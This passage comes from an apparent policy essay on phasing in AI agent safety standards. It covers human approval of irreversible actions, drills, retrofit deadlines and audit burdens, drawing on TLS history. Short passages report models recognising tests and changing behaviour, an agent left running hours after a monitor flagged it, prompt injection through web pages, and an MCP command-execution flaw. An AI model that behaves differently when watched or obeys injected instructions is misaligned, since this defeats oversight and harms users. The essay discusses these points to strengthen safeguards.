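These techniques can be combined in one requirement, that a person must approve an agent's irreversible actions. *Acting with AI* (2026) offers a starting point by requiring the agent to describe a high-risk action and get explicit confirmation before taking it. But asking for approval too often defeats the purpose. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) recommends blocking some actions outright, allowing low-risk ones automatically and sending only the rest to a person. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) also describes approval of every action as impossible, and proposes relaxing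 the requirement for agents that have proved reliable.

In this example, the main document contains three permanent rules:

1. An action is irreversible unless the user can completely undo it within 30 days.
2. Every action has a type from a public list, which marks some types as minor. A system MUST treat a type it does not recognise as irreversible and not minor.
3. Every approval MUST leave a record of the action, the approver and the version of the companion document.

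The second rule is the opposite of the one in TLS, where a server can safely ignore an extension it does not recognize, and should. The rules differ because letting an agent perform an unknown type of action is unsafe. Testers can check the second rule with made-up action types, much as browsers send meaningless values to check that servers ignore them.

The companion document changes every year:

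| | Version 1 | Version 2 | Version 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| New systems must comply from | 1 July 2027 | 1 July 2028 | 1 July 2029 |
| Human approval | MUST for irreversible deletions and for irreversible payments above €500; SHOULD+ for other irreversible actions that are not minor | MUST for all irreversible actions that are not minor | As in version 2, and MUST when minor actions add up to a set limit |
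| Drills | SHOULD+ run them | MUST run 300 a year and publish the results; SHOULD+ stop 90% of planted actions | MUST stop 90% of planted actions |
| Existing systems must comply from | 1 January 2029 | 1 January 2030 | 1 January 2031 |
| Shortest notice in an emergency | 90 days | 30 days | 7 days |

Version 1 has a narrow MUST requirement because many products could not meet a broad one in 2027. Its SHOULD+ items become mandatory a year later, on a date developers already know. Existing systems always get 18 months longer than new ones to comply, but no system is permanently exempt.

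The limit on minor actions comes from *The Controllability Trap* (2026), a proposal for military agents. It scores each action from 0 (fully reversible) to 1 (fully irreversible) and makes the agent pause when the total reaches a set budget. With a budget of 1, an agent could take ten actions that scored 0.1 each before it had to ask for new authority. This would pause an agent that was sending thousands of unwanted emails, even though each email was minor.

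The emergency clause could read: "If an action type is causing serious harm, the panel MAY bring forward any deadline that affects it, with at least the stated notice. A system that cannot comply in time MUST stop performing that type of action. The order lapses after six months unless the committee confirms it." A hospital's agent might have to stop making payments for a few weeks but could still book appointments.

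The 90% target is demanding. In Anthropic's test of dangerous commands, people stopped 13.6% and the automated check stopped 89%. Together they would stop about 90.5% if their failures were unrelated. The failures probably are related, since a well-disguised command may fool both, and that would lower the combined rate. The results published under version 2 would show whether 90% was realistic before it became mandatory.

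Developers can reduce the burden of requiring approval for irreversible actions in two ways. They can make more actions reversible, so that fewer need approval. They can also let an agent continue with unrelated work while it waits for approval, as *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) suggests, which gives customers less reason to switch approvals off. Relaxing the requirement for reliable agents is riskier, because an agent's good record is evidence about its current model, which the developer may replace within months.

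### When a retrofit deadline is needed

The committee could leave existing systems alone and wait for their owners to replace them. If owners replace 40% of the remaining old systems each year, 60% are left after one year, 36% after two and 21.6% after three. After *t* years the share is 0.6^*t*.

This assumes that every system is equally likely to go, but the owners who are slow this year are often slow next year too. Suppose owners replace half of the systems at a rate of 70% a year and the other half at 10%. The first year looks the same, but the later ones do not:

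| Years since the new version | Left if the rate is 40% for all | Left if it is 70% for half and 10% for half |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 60% |
| 2 | 36% | 45% |
| 3 | 21.6% | 37.8% |
| 5 | 7.8% | 29.6% |

A committee that looked only at the first year's figures could therefore be far too optimistic. This is another reason to keep counting old versions.

The committee needs a retrofit deadline when replacement alone would leave more old systems running than it can accept by the date that matters. If it can accept 5% after three years, it needs a deadline in both cases, because even in the faster one replacement would take nearly six years to reach that level. If it can accept 40%, it doesn't need a deadline. Replacement hardly helps in an emergency, since about 88% of old systems would still be running after 90 days.

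In the three-version example, 46% of the older systems would remain when their 18-month deadline for version 1 arrived, and their owners would have to update or withdraw them, which can be expensive. *Self-Certification of High-Risk AI Systems* (2026) describes an attempt to make an existing facial emotion recognition program meet the requirements of a German assessment catalogue. The original training data lacked the demographic information needed to check for fairness, and the researchers had to rebuild the system completely. An approval step should usually be easier to add, because a company can put it in the payment system without changing the model.

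### Served models, integrations and downloaded weights

A single deadline would suit few AI systems, because developers have very different degrees of control over them.

A developer that runs the model on its own computers can update every customer within days, so the committee could give such systems a much earlier deadline for meeting a tightened standard. But customers may not know what has changed. *Update Opacity* (2026) argues that the EU's AI Act controls changes to high-risk systems but does not do enough to make those changes understandable to different users. A central update can also weaken a safeguard for every customer at once, so developers should have to announce changes that weaken safeguards as well as those that strengthen them.

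Integrations with customers' own software take longer to update. If version 2 adds a field to the approval record, a hospital's booking system may reject the new record until somebody updates it. The developer can support both formats until the retrofit deadline, but then has to drop the old one, or it will never disappear.

Bucknall, Byrley and Hammond (2026), in *From TCP/IP to MCP*, describe a security fix that ran into this problem. In April 2026, the company OX Security reported that MCP's official software passed commands from a settings file straight to the operating system, so an attacker who could alter the file could run any program. One proposed fix would have allowed only verified servers to start, but it would have broken the way every existing local server starts. Such a fix becomes more disruptive as people build more servers. Anthropic replied that MCP is designed to run with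 trusted settings, and left the makers of host applications to protect them.

A new version of a standard has no effect on model weights that people have already downloaded, and nobody can count the copies to estimate how quickly they are being replaced. Before releasing weights, a developer should therefore have to meet any requirements on the model itself that are already scheduled for later versions of the standard.

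### Where the comparison with TLS fails

TLS is a poor guide to handling opposition to tighter standards, because Thomson and Pauly base their remedies on the assumption that nobody is deliberately blocking change. The only strong measure they recommend is encryption to keep outsiders from interfering. But an AI developer that finds a safety rule too expensive is an insider. It may sit on the committee, argue for a weaker companion document and do only enough to pass the drills. Fines, insurance terms and independent evaluators would have more effect on such a company than better-designed version numbers.

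Failures are also harder to see with AI agents than with TLS. When a TLS handshake fails, the user gets an error message and the browser maker can count the errors, but when a person approves a harmful action without reading it, the agent reports success. Even when a monitor detects a problem quickly, the agent may not be stopped quickly. In an incident disclosed by OpenAI and cited by Pistillo and colleagues, a monitor flagged an agent's behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began to review it three minutes later, but the agent kept running for another two and a half hours.

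Passing a known test is weaker evidence of how an AI model will behave in use than it is for a server. A server that handles a meaningless value correctly in a test will do the same for a customer, because its software cannot detect that it is being tested. Pistillo and colleagues report that AI models increasingly recognise tests and change their behaviour, and that standard evaluations recently failed to distinguish ordinary models from ones that researchers had trained to be misaligned. Committees should keep some tests secret and change them often, although developers then cannot be sure in advance that they will pass.

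When the IETF withdrew TLS 1.0, a better replacement was already available. Bucknall and colleagues point out that many weaknesses in AI agents have no robust technical solution yet. For example, an agent may obey malicious instructions hidden in a web page, however carefully the protocol checks who sent the page. If a committee writes a MUST for a safeguard that nobody knows how to build, developers can comply only by withdrawing the product. That may be the right result for the most dangerous uses, and the committee should say so openly.

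### What frequent change costs small developers and auditors

A website owner who renews certificates by hand must do so about once a year under a 398-day limit and about eight times a year under a 47-day limit. Software can do all eight renewals at almost no cost. AI audits are harder to automate, especially if they test people. If an audit cost €30,000, four a year would cost €120,000, which a large developer could easily pay but a company with five employees might not.

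Trout and colleagues acknowledge this drawback in their comparison of standards, describing AIUC-1, which is revised quarterly, as more burdensome than the ISO standards and "something of a moving target". Auditors also have to keep up with revisions. In the second half of 2029, the three-version example would require them to check new systems against version 3, some older ones against version 2 and the oldest against version 1. Drills add to their work because designing a fair test of human attention takes research skills that many auditors lack.

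In *The Necessity of AI Audit Standards Boards* (2024), Manheim, Martin and colleagues expected fixed audit standards to become inadequate within a year and thought that a growing number of inconsistent standards would do harm. They proposed a permanent board to keep audit methods up to date. A small company would spend less on one well-maintained set of tests than on several competing sets, provided that large developers did not control the board.

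The history of web encryption suggests that it would also help to make secure options easier to adopt and to warn users about insecure ones. According to Bucknall and colleagues, half of the most popular websites still used unencrypted connections by default in 2017, 17 years after the IETF had published the secure alternative. Certificates cost money and were notoriously difficult to install. Adoption spread after the service Let's Encrypt made certificates free and easy to install, browsers began to warn users about unencrypted sites, and the US government required encryption on its own sites. Bucknall and colleagues suggest free, automatic security scans for MCP servers, and warnings in the official software when an agent connects to an unverified server.

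A standards body could publish a free drill kit and ready-made code for the approval record to help developers meet the approval rule. It could also give small developers more time to comply, but only for agents that cannot do much damage. A five-person company whose agent can empty customers' bank accounts needs the same approval step as a large company with a similar agent.
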